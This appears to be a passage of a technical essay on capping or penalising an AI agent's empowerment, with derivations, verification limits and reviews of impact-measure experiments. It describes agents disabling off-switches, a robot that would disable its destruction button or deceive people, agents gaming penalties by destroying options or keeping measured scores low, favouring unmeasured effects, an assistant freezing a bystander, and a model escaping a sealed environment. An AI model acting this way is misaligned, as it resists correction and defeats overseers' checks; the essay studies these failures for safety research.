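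A cap well below 1 bit also limits probabilities. The dual formula, used earlier to find upper bounds, implies that some distribution q lies within the capacity of every action sequence's outcome distribution. Under a cap of c bits, D(P_a ‖ q) ≤ c for every sequence a. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, turns a KL divergence into a limit on probabilities. For any event E,

|P_a(E) − q(E)| ≤ √(c ln 2 / 2).

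Any two sequences a and b are both this close to q, so they can be at most twice as far from each other:

|P_a(E) − P_b(E)| ≤ √(2c ln 2).

If empowerment is capped at 0.01 bits, an agent's choice of actions can change the probability of any measured outcome by at most 0.12. This limit rises with the cap and reaches 1 at about 0.72 bits, above which it no longer restricts the change (own calculation).

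A tighter limit comes from having a fair coin decide which of two action sequences the agent follows (own derivation). If the two sequences differ by δ in how likely they make an event, an observer who sees only whether the event happened can guess the coin correctly with probability (1 + δ)/2. By Fano's inequality, the outcome carries at least 1 − h((1 + δ)/2) bits about the coin, where h is again the entropy of a biased coin, so empowerment is at least that high. A cap of half a bit therefore limits δ to 78 percentage points, compared with 83 from Pinsker's inequality. In the noisy world of left and right, the agent can raise the chance of ending up on the left from 10% to 90%, which is the largest change possible with its empowerment of 0.53 bits. At 1 bit the limit disappears, since 1 bit is enough to decide with certainty whether something happens.

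These limits hold whatever the agent's goals are and however well it plans, because they cover every action sequence available to it. Similar limits based on POWER or individual power would require a distribution over rewards or a list of goals. Limits based on empowerment are therefore attractive to a designer who doesn't know the agent's goals.

### The price of a low cap

Suppose an agent can either do nothing, which is safe, or try to cause a disaster and succeed with probability p. The lamp with the unreliable switch was a channel of the same kind, with p = 0.5. Its capacity in general is

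log₂(1 + p(1 − p)^((1−p)/p)).

For small p this is about 0.53p, so halving the chance of disaster roughly halves the number of bits.

The table compares these values with an ordinary task, in which someone asks the agent to enter one of five rooms. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and succeeding every time requires log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The last column gives the highest average success rate possible under Fano's inequality for an agent with the empowerment in the middle column (own calculation).

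| Chance of disaster if the agent tries | Empowerment | Best success rate with five rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 bits | 23.5% |
| 10% | 0.055 bits | 31.7% |
| 50% | 0.32 bits | 50% |
| 100% | 1 bit | 74.7% |

A designer who relied on the cap alone to keep the chance of disaster at 1% would have to set it at 0.005 bits. The agent would then find the right room hardly more often than by guessing. Letting it choose a room reliably would take more than 400 times as many bits. But a cap of 1 bit or more allows the chance of disaster to reach 100%, and even an agent that only gives reliable yes-or-no answers needs 1 bit.

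Knowing that inaction is safe improves the guarantee. With a cap of 0.01 bits, the general limit allows the agent to change the probability of a disaster by up to 12 percentage points. If doing nothing carries no risk, the same cap keeps the probability below 1.9% (own calculation). But this knowledge doesn't make the capped agent much more useful, because a cap of 0.01 bits still limits its success rate with five rooms to about 25%.

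A penalty is weaker than a cap because an agent can accept it in exchange for enough reward. If the penalty is one point per bit, an agent that would gain two points from a blackout still has a reason to acquire the button. The penalty is 2.32 points for the choice among five rooms and only 1 point for the button, so it discourages the harmless ability more (own calculation). Raising the penalty per bit increases both amounts in the same proportion.

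### Conditions

A cap limits the differences between an agent's options, so it bounds the harm only if at least one of those options is safe. A machine that leaks poison whatever it does has no empowerment over the leak. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, accept the same consequence for their reward-based measure of power. If every action available to one agent lowers another agent's reward by 10 points, the first has no power over the second by their measure. The calculation therefore has to include doing nothing, or switching off, as an option, and somebody has to know that this option is safe.

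For a cap to limit harm, the harm must also show up in the measured state. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice to a person. The paper's worked example has just one task state, so the adviser could take over everything the person does without changing the state. An overseer who capped empowerment over the state alone would find 0 bits. Oberman therefore measures influence on the person's action and the next state together.

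Empowerment doesn't count harm that comes after the horizon. In the version that Ji and colleagues use, the agent stops at a random time, and only the state at that moment matters. If the agent has a 1% chance of stopping at each step, it has less than a 0.7% chance of still being active after 500 steps. If its only choice is whether to cause a disaster at that point, and it can do so with certainty, its empowerment is only 0.0035 bits, which is below the cap of 0.005 bits that was supposed to limit the risk to 1% (own calculation).

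The original definition measures the horizon in actions, so empowerment depends on what counts as one action. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) call empowerment "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding" in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. For example, a blackout that takes one press of a button is worth 1 bit at a horizon of five steps. If the agent has to type a ten-character command instead, one character per step, the same blackout is worth nothing at that horizon.

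Applying the cap to one short period after another doesn't solve this, because small risks add up. An agent with a cap of 0.01 bits per period could have a 1.9% chance of causing a disaster in each period, which makes the chance of a disaster over 100 periods about 85% (own calculation). Oberman derives a related result for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. If an adviser can shift the probability of any next event by at most κ, the person's total reward can change by at most κ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and κ = 1%, this bound is 100 points, which is also the maximum possible total, so the bound is useless. The actual loss could also be large, since an irreversible disaster with a 1% chance at each step would lower the expected total from 100 points to about 50 (own calculation).

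The limit must hold in every state the agent can reach, not only at the start. In Oberman's model, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice grows as the adviser builds reliance. A message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway, so checking each message's immediate effect doesn't detect it. A limit certified once at deployment therefore gives no useful bound on the eventual loss. In the worked example, the optimal adviser never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. If someone outside the relationship keeps the cap in place, it does bound how much the person loses of what they could guarantee for themselves, but it doesn't recover value that the adviser has already steered away.

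Finally, the channel has to allow for an agent that reacts to what it sees. In the example of the coin and the lamp, an agent that sees the coin before acting could still light the lamp at will under a cap on open-loop empowerment, even if a lit lamp were the disaster. The channel's inputs should therefore be policies, as in Ji and colleagues' version, instead of fixed action sequences. The dual formula also holds for that version, so by Pinsker's inequality a cap limits how much any two policies can differ in the probability of a future state. The argument with the coin also works for the closed-loop measure over whole paths, with the coin choosing between two policies (own derivation).

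This makes the cap more demanding, because closed-loop empowerment over whole paths is often higher than the open-loop measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that closed-loop empowerment can't exceed T log₂ m for an agent with m actions and T steps. A designer could therefore enforce a cap without a model of the world, by limiting the number of actions. With two actions and three steps, empowerment can't exceed 3 bits, but one of the two actions could still be pressing the button.

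### Weights and separate caps

A designer could answer the button example by weighting outcomes by their importance. Suppose the designer accepts an expected loss of ten household power cuts. The agent may then cause a blackout of a million houses with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to a cap of about 0.000005 bits on that choice. Its control over whether a single house has power needs no cap (own calculation). This removes the objection, but somebody has to decide how bad each outcome is, including outcomes that are harder to compare than power cuts. Once those values are set, the weighted cap is just a limit on expected harm in other units, and the designer could limit the expected loss directly without calculating bits.

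A designer could instead cap each channel separately. One channel might record only whether the blackout happens, with a cap of 0.005 bits, while the choice of room has no cap. The agent can then enter any of the five rooms reliably and has at most a 1% chance of causing the blackout, provided that doing nothing is safe. This seems to me the most practical form of the idea, since it avoids the trade-off in the table. It also requires less detail than a full set of weights, because the designer only has to name the disasters and choose a cap for each. Those choices are still value judgements, though, and they bring back the kind of list that empowerment was meant to replace, with no cap on any disaster the designer didn't think to name.

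Separate caps can also miss harm that depends on a combination of variables. Suppose two valves start in the same position, both open or both closed with equal probability, and the agent can turn one of them or leave both alone. Each valve is open half the time whatever the agent does, so the agent has 0 bits of control over either one. But the pipe bursts if the valves don't match, and the agent has 1 bit of control over whether they match (own calculation). To be safe, the designer would have to cap combinations too, and ten variables have 1,023 of them. A single cap on all ten variables together would cover every combination, but it would again restrict harmless choices.

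Another option is to penalise changes in empowerment instead of its level. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) finds that penalising any fall in empowerment compared with a baseline would miss some side effects. For example, an agent might take sushi off a conveyor belt and put a vase in its place, where the vase will break. The agent loses the options involving the vase but gains others involving the sushi, so its empowerment could stay the same. Somebody would have to specify that the vase matters more for the exchange to count as a loss.

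A designer might also protect people's empowerment and leave the agent's uncapped, but would then have to decide whose empowerment to protect. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of randomly generated environments. Even with one person, more empowerment needn't help anybody attain a goal, as the switchboard example showed.

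### Experiments on penalising power

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to cap or penalise an agent's own empowerment. The closest experiments penalise quantities defined through rewards.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation, which gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. The method penalizes each action by how much it changes the agent's ability to earn each auxiliary reward, compared with doing nothing, summed over all the auxiliary rewards. Gains in ability add to the penalty just as losses do. The researchers generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough to avoid side effects, so a designer doesn't have to choose them carefully.

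They used five small grid worlds, each with its own trap. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it. In another, the agent can disable its off-switch. The agent with the penalty behaved as intended in all five worlds, while an ordinary agent did so in two. A version that penalised only losses of ability failed the off-switch test, because avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can do. This supports the 2016 proposal's idea that penalising gains in ability can discourage an agent from escaping control. However, when the penalty's weight was above 1, the agent never finished an episode by reaching the goal.

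This method penalises a change in ability, whereas a penalty on empowerment would apply to the level of empowerment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that the method also works in more complex environments, based on the cell simulation Conway's Game of Life, without making the agent worse at its task. But Turner presents it as a way to reduce an agent's impact, and writes that the thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

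Li and Dennis penalised power between agents in a team. They define one agent's power over another as the reward the other would lose if the first acted against it for one step. The penalty applies to the agent subject to this power, not the one that holds it. In a simple game, one option earns 3 points but lets an opponent reduce them to 0, while another earns a guaranteed 2. An agent with the penalty prefers the safe option once the weight on power exceeds one third.

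The larger experiments used a simulated kitchen in which two cooks make soup. The cooks can share a pot in the middle or walk further to private ones. The fastest arrangement produces nine soups, with one cook at the shared pot and the other at a private pot. But the second cook passes the shared pot and could drop in a wrong ingredient, which nobody can remove. If both use private pots, they make eight soups and neither can spoil the other's. The table gives averages over five training runs, with power summed over an episode.

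| Kitchen | Training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Task only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary | With penalty | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive | Task only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosive | With penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the explosive kitchen, a wrong ingredient causes an explosion and a loss of 100,000 points. The penalty reduced power by about 60% in the ordinary kitchen and by more than 99.8% in the explosive one, and it reduced the task reward by about 10% in both. Li and Dennis also tried training the cooks with occasional hostile moves instead of an explicit penalty. This worked in the ordinary kitchen but not in the explosive one, where they limited hostile moves to one step in 10,000, so the cooks seldom experienced them. *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization*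 (2024) applies the same kind of penalty to agents that communicate.

These results show that a penalty on power can make a team safer with a modest loss in performance, at least in a small simulation with a known reward. They don't apply to empowerment. A cook has six actions to choose from in each step, so one-step empowerment can't exceed 2.58 bits in either kitchen (own calculation). If the explosion changes only the score, a cook's empowerment is the same in both kitchens, although one wrong ingredient does far more damage in the second. Li and Dennis's measure reflects the difference because the reward already includes the loss from an explosion.

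## Can a cap be checked, and what behaviour would it encourage?

A cap on empowerment limits harm only if it holds, so it has to be verified. This requires an upper bound on the agent's true empowerment.

The estimators that work in large environments don't provide a guaranteed upper bound. Some give lower bounds, and others give approximations that may be too high or too low. A lower bound of 2 bits proves that the agent is over a cap of 1 bit, but a lower bound of 0.001 bits doesn't prove that it is under the cap, because the network may have learned badly or the agent may never have tried the actions that matter. Estimates from recorded behaviour are even weaker evidence because they measure effective empowerment. An agent that has never pressed the blackout button scores 0 for it, and an agent that knew about the measurement could keep its score low by behaving predictably.

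### Upper bounds from a model

The dual formula gives upper bounds only if the overseer has the right probabilities for every action sequence. Small errors matter when the cap is low. Suppose that in the overseer's model no action sequence can cause a disaster, but in reality one sequence causes it 1% of the time. Empowerment calculated from the model is 0 bits, but the true value is about 0.005 bits, which is the entire cap meant to keep the risk at 1%.

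Testing the sequences directly takes too many trials. If a single sequence causes no disaster in about 300 trials, we can be 95% confident that it causes one less than 1% of the time. Reaching the same confidence for all 9.8 million ten-step sequences at once takes about 1,900 trials of each, or 19 billion in total (own calculation). Outside a simulator, every trial also risks the disaster.

A cruder bound needs less computation. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that one-step empowerment can't exceed the following quantity. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which any action can produce it, add up these probabilities, and take the logarithm. The proof doesn't depend on what counts as an action, so whole policies can take the place of single actions (own derivation):

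E ≤ log₂ Σ max P(s),

where the sum runs over the end states s and each maximum over all policies. In the noisy world of left and right, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, which gives a bound of 0.85 bits where the true value is 0.53. For an agent that can either do nothing safely or cause a disaster 1% of the time, the bound is 0.014 bits, nearly three times the true value (own calculation).

Finding the best policy for reaching one end state is an ordinary planning problem. For a maze of 100 cells, the overseer solves 100 such problems instead of listing every plan. The bound is invalid if the planner misses a better policy or the model is wrong, so the overseer has to trust the model instead of the agent. Nobody has a model reliable enough for an agent on the open internet.

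### Limiting the interface

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed that empowerment can't exceed the number of steps times log₂ of the number of actions. This bound can be calculated without a model of the world.

For a language model that writes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is 1,000 × 16.6, or about 16,600 bits (own calculation). This is far too loose to exclude harm, since 1 bit is enough to choose between a disaster and no disaster, and even a single token allows 16.6 bits.

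A designer can tighten the bound by narrowing the interface. An agent that can only pick one of eight prepared replies has at most 3 bits of empowerment. But the designer has to count everything the agent can vary. If the agent can also choose in which second of a minute to reply, and anything reacts to the timing, the limit rises to 8.9 bits (own calculation). The real interface may also be wider than the intended one. In Song and colleagues' tests, for example, the model left its sealed copy of Reddit.

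Restricting an agent to a menu of options can't bring the limit on its empowerment below 1 bit if the menu has two or more options. For a lower limit, the designer has to let chance decide whether the agent's choice takes effect. Suppose a gatekeeper randomly passes on a yes-or-no choice one time in 200 and otherwise substitutes a fixed default. Empowerment is then at most 0.005 bits (own calculation), but the agent's answer makes no difference in 199 of 200 cases.

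### Breaking the vase

When a designer narrows the interface, the agent just has fewer abilities. But if the designer writes a cap or penalty into the agent's reward, the agent can gain by lowering its own empowerment. Amodei and colleagues point out that a penalty might lead an agent to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

Suppose an agent can go to any of eight rooms and can also break a vase or leave it whole. This gives it 16 possible outcomes, or 4 bits of empowerment. If it breaks the vase, only the choice of room remains, or 3 bits. With a penalty of one point per bit, breaking the vase lowers the penalty by one point. A cap of 3 bits also encourages the agent to break the vase if it wants to keep access to all eight rooms, because the vase is the easiest option to give up. A cap of 5 bits gives it no reason to break the vase (own calculation). A cap therefore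 distorts behaviour only when the agent is near or above the limit, while a penalty does so at every level.

The vase is one example of how irreversible acts use up options. In the earlier example of ten lamps that can't be put out once lit, an agent with ten coins and ten steps has 10 bits of empowerment while the lamps are dark and 0 bits once they are all lit. A penalty on empowerment therefore rewards the agent for lighting every lamp, whether or not anybody wants them lit.

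An agent can also lower its score by making its own actions less reliable. If a machine that can turn left or right loosens its steering until it goes the wrong way one time in ten, its score falls from 1 bit to 0.53. The penalty falls by almost half, but the machine can still make either direction 90% likely and is hardly safer.

The previous section described harm that a cap misses because it comes after the horizon or outside the measured state. When the measurement is used as a penalty in the reward, these gaps also give the agent an incentive to choose plans whose effects go unmeasured. If two plans achieve the same result and one has its effects just after the horizon, only the other adds to the penalty. The same applies to effects on variables that the state leaves out.

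Effects through other agents are harder to deal with. An agent that starts another program and can no longer steer it has little empowerment over what the program does next, however large the consequences. Any search for high reward will favour behaviour whose effects the measure leaves out, even if the agent has no intention of evading the rule, and a better search will find more of these gaps. A longer horizon and a fuller state description close some of the gaps, but they also make the measure include more harmless control.

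### Comparing with doing nothing

The main reply to the vase problem is to penalise changes in what the agent can do instead of how much it can do. Breaking the vase is then penalised because it changes the agent's available options. This requires a baseline to measure the change from.

The starting state is a poor baseline. Amodei and colleagues, writing about side-effect penalties in general, note that an agent penalised for any distance from the starting state would also resist natural changes and other people's actions. Comparing with a future in which the agent does nothing avoids this, but doing nothing can be harmful, as in their example of an agent that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. They suggest comparing with a policy that is known to be safe, even if it does the task badly.

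Attainable utility preservation, the method tested in the five grid worlds described earlier, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Turner motivates it with a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified the wrong reward. They can correct the reward afterwards, but the equipment stays broken. The hope is that an agent that can still pursue a range of random goals will also be able to pursue the right one when somebody supplies it.

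Leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty for an action a is

λ × Σ | Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing) |.

Here Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could earn from the i-th auxiliary reward after taking action a, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose one auxiliary reward gives a point if the vase ends up whole and another gives a point if it ends up broken. An agent that leaves the vase alone could still earn either. Breaking it reduces the first value from 1 to 0, so the penalty is λ (own calculation), which removes the incentive to break the vase.

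Depending on the baseline, a penalty for changing the world can encourage an agent to undo its own work. Suppose a robot is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, the robot is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. It can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty. If the baseline is instead doing nothing from the present moment, this incentive disappears, because leaving the rescued vase alone incurs no penalty.

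In the off-switch test, the penalty for disabling the switch nearly disappears if "doing nothing" means waiting for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible. For most goals, the best plan after that step is to disable the switch, so disabling it now changes almost nothing. The comparison has to assume that the agent keeps waiting for several steps, long enough for the shutdown to happen.

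### Losses only, or gains as well?

Some impact measures penalise only losses of ability, while attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. The argument for counting only losses is that many gains are good. A robot that catches a falling vase preserves an option that would have disappeared if it had done nothing, and a measure that also counts gains penalises it for the rescue. Such a measure also discourages the robot from fetching a key it needs for its task.

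The main argument for penalising gains as well as losses comes from the off-switch. An agent that is about to be switched off can earn nothing more from any auxiliary reward. If disabling the switch would let it earn one point from each of five auxiliary rewards, the penalty is 5λ when gains count and 0 when only losses do (own calculation). This is why the version that counted only losses failed the off-switch test. The argument seems decisive for anyone who wants to limit an agent's power, because a penalty on losses alone does nothing to stop the agent from acquiring more. The drawback of counting gains is that the agent also avoids useful ones.

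Attainable utility preservation avoids the vase problem and doesn't need an absolute number of bits, but it still depends on accurate estimates of what the agent could achieve. These estimates, the values Qᵢ, are usually learned, and an underestimate hides a gain in power just as a low empowerment reading does. The method also measures side effects only by how they change the agent's own abilities. If a robot runs on a battery and none of its auxiliary rewards concerns the houses, cutting their electricity may hardly change any Qᵢ. Amodei and colleagues say that a side effect matters because of the harm it does to others, and that there is no need to avoid one that everybody likes.

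### What happens to a bystander

A measure could instead track how much control other people keep. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an assistant looks after only one person. The 27–56% range that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite comes from a 2026 revision of this paper.

Each test takes place on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each take the shortest path to their own goal and get a new goal when they reach it. The assistant learns to maximise either the user's empowerment or the user's progress towards a goal that it infers. The researchers count the bystander as disempowered if their effective empowerment over three steps is at all lower than when the assistant acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities, and the table gives the share of layouts in which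 the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points. The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows.

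The 96% figure is the clearest result. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that gets in the user's way, and removes it by freezing the bystander. The assistant that maximises empowerment calculates the user's options assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it has already allowed for the movements and gains less by stopping them.

Most of the other percentages are hard to interpret. If an assistant made no difference on average, estimation error alone would produce a small fall in about half of the layouts, and 43%, 49% and 56% are all within two standard errors of 50%. The percentages also don't show how much control the bystander lost. Individual cases are more informative. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started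 behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would never help the user. A rule that treats doing nothing as harmless would allow this inaction.

The published procedure fixes one action by the person, lets everybody move at random for the remaining steps, and records only where the person ends up. On open ground with the usual five moves, this gives 0.71 bits, whereas three-step empowerment is 4.64 bits (own calculation). The published measure can detect that somebody is stuck, but not that they have lost a tool, money or access to information.

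Measuring people's empowerment still has an advantage over counting the states they might end up in. Suppose an assistant switches somebody's lamp on and off at random, whatever the person does with the wall switch. A count would still include both the lit and dark states, but the person has 0 bits of control over the lamp.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 further layouts with a key, and in 106 of them an assistant trained to serve only the user had reduced the bystander's control. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the others. The bystander earned more reward and the user earned less. The researchers weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that no choice of weights is obviously right. The assistant also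 has to know which actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

### Making people's power the objective

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a robot whose whole objective is the power of the people around it. They replace empowerment with an early form of individual power. The robot doesn't try to find out which goal anyone has.

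Heitzig and Potham give up channel capacity partly because it ignores human error. A robot that maximised a person's empowerment would offer as many options as possible. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. They choose correctly 56% of the time with 9 options, but only 9% of the time with 100. Increasing the options from 9 to 100 raises empowerment as usually defined from 3.17 to 6.64 bits, while individual power (with the exponent ζ set to 2) falls from 1.47 to −0.25 bits. For this person, individual power is highest at nine options (own calculation from Heitzig and Potham's formula).

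The objective also limits trades between people. In the 2026 version, with a standard setting, the combined power of several people is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I),

where I is each person's individual power and the sum runs over everyone. Two people with 1 bit each have a combined power of 0. Suppose the robot could give one of them 10 bits by taking away the other's only choice. The total would rise from 2 bits to 10, so an objective that simply added up bits would accept the trade. P falls slightly below 0, so this robot would refuse (own calculation). However much the first person gained, it could not make up for the second person's loss.

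The only experiment used a small grid world in which a locked door stood between a person and their goal. The robot counted every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without a stated goal, but not that it has an advantage over empowerment, since opening the door would raise empowerment too.

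Heitzig and Potham report no experiments in their 2026 paper, but they work out what the robot would do in simple situations. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot asks for one confirmation before acting. It would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might deceive people about how others will behave if false beliefs helped them coordinate, and it might gain more power for itself than it gives to anyone. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether all of these effects are undesirable. The disabled button is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a cap to keep control of the robot.

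A designer could also use human power as a constraint, for example by forbidding the robot to let it fall below its starting level. Heitzig and Potham warn that every policy might violate such a rule. If a storm is about to cut off a town, human power may fall whatever the robot does.

An objective or constraint of this kind avoids several difficulties of capping the agent's empowerment. A blackout is measured by how much it affects people's ability to achieve their goals, rather than as 1 bit. Breaking a vase lowers the power of anyone who might want it whole. Switches that matter to nobody add nothing to the score, and swapping buttons lowers it until people learn to use them.

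But the result depends on the list of goals. Replacing the goal of being in the garden with ten goals, one for each flower bed, can add 3.3 bits without giving anyone a new ability (own calculation). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this kind of measure can exploit the choice of goals. Heitzig and Potham also expect that errors in the robot's model of human behaviour could lead to "wishful thinking" about how much people can do.

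Checking is somewhat easier when the aim is to protect people's control. Confirming that someone's empowerment stays above a floor requires a lower bound, which many existing estimators provide. An overseer could also apply the overlapping-goals version of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' lower bound on goal revelation to a deployed system's records. If people attain their goals 80% of the time and a random goal would come true 5% of the time, the bound is 2.75 bits. If their success rate drops to 60%, the bound falls to 1.65 bits (own calculation).

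The calculation needs records of what people were trying to do, and a falling lower bound doesn't prove that the true value has fallen. But a drop in the success rate is a useful warning that an overseer can notice without a model of the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the bound only for monitoring, because a system trained to raise its own measurement would corrupt that measurement.
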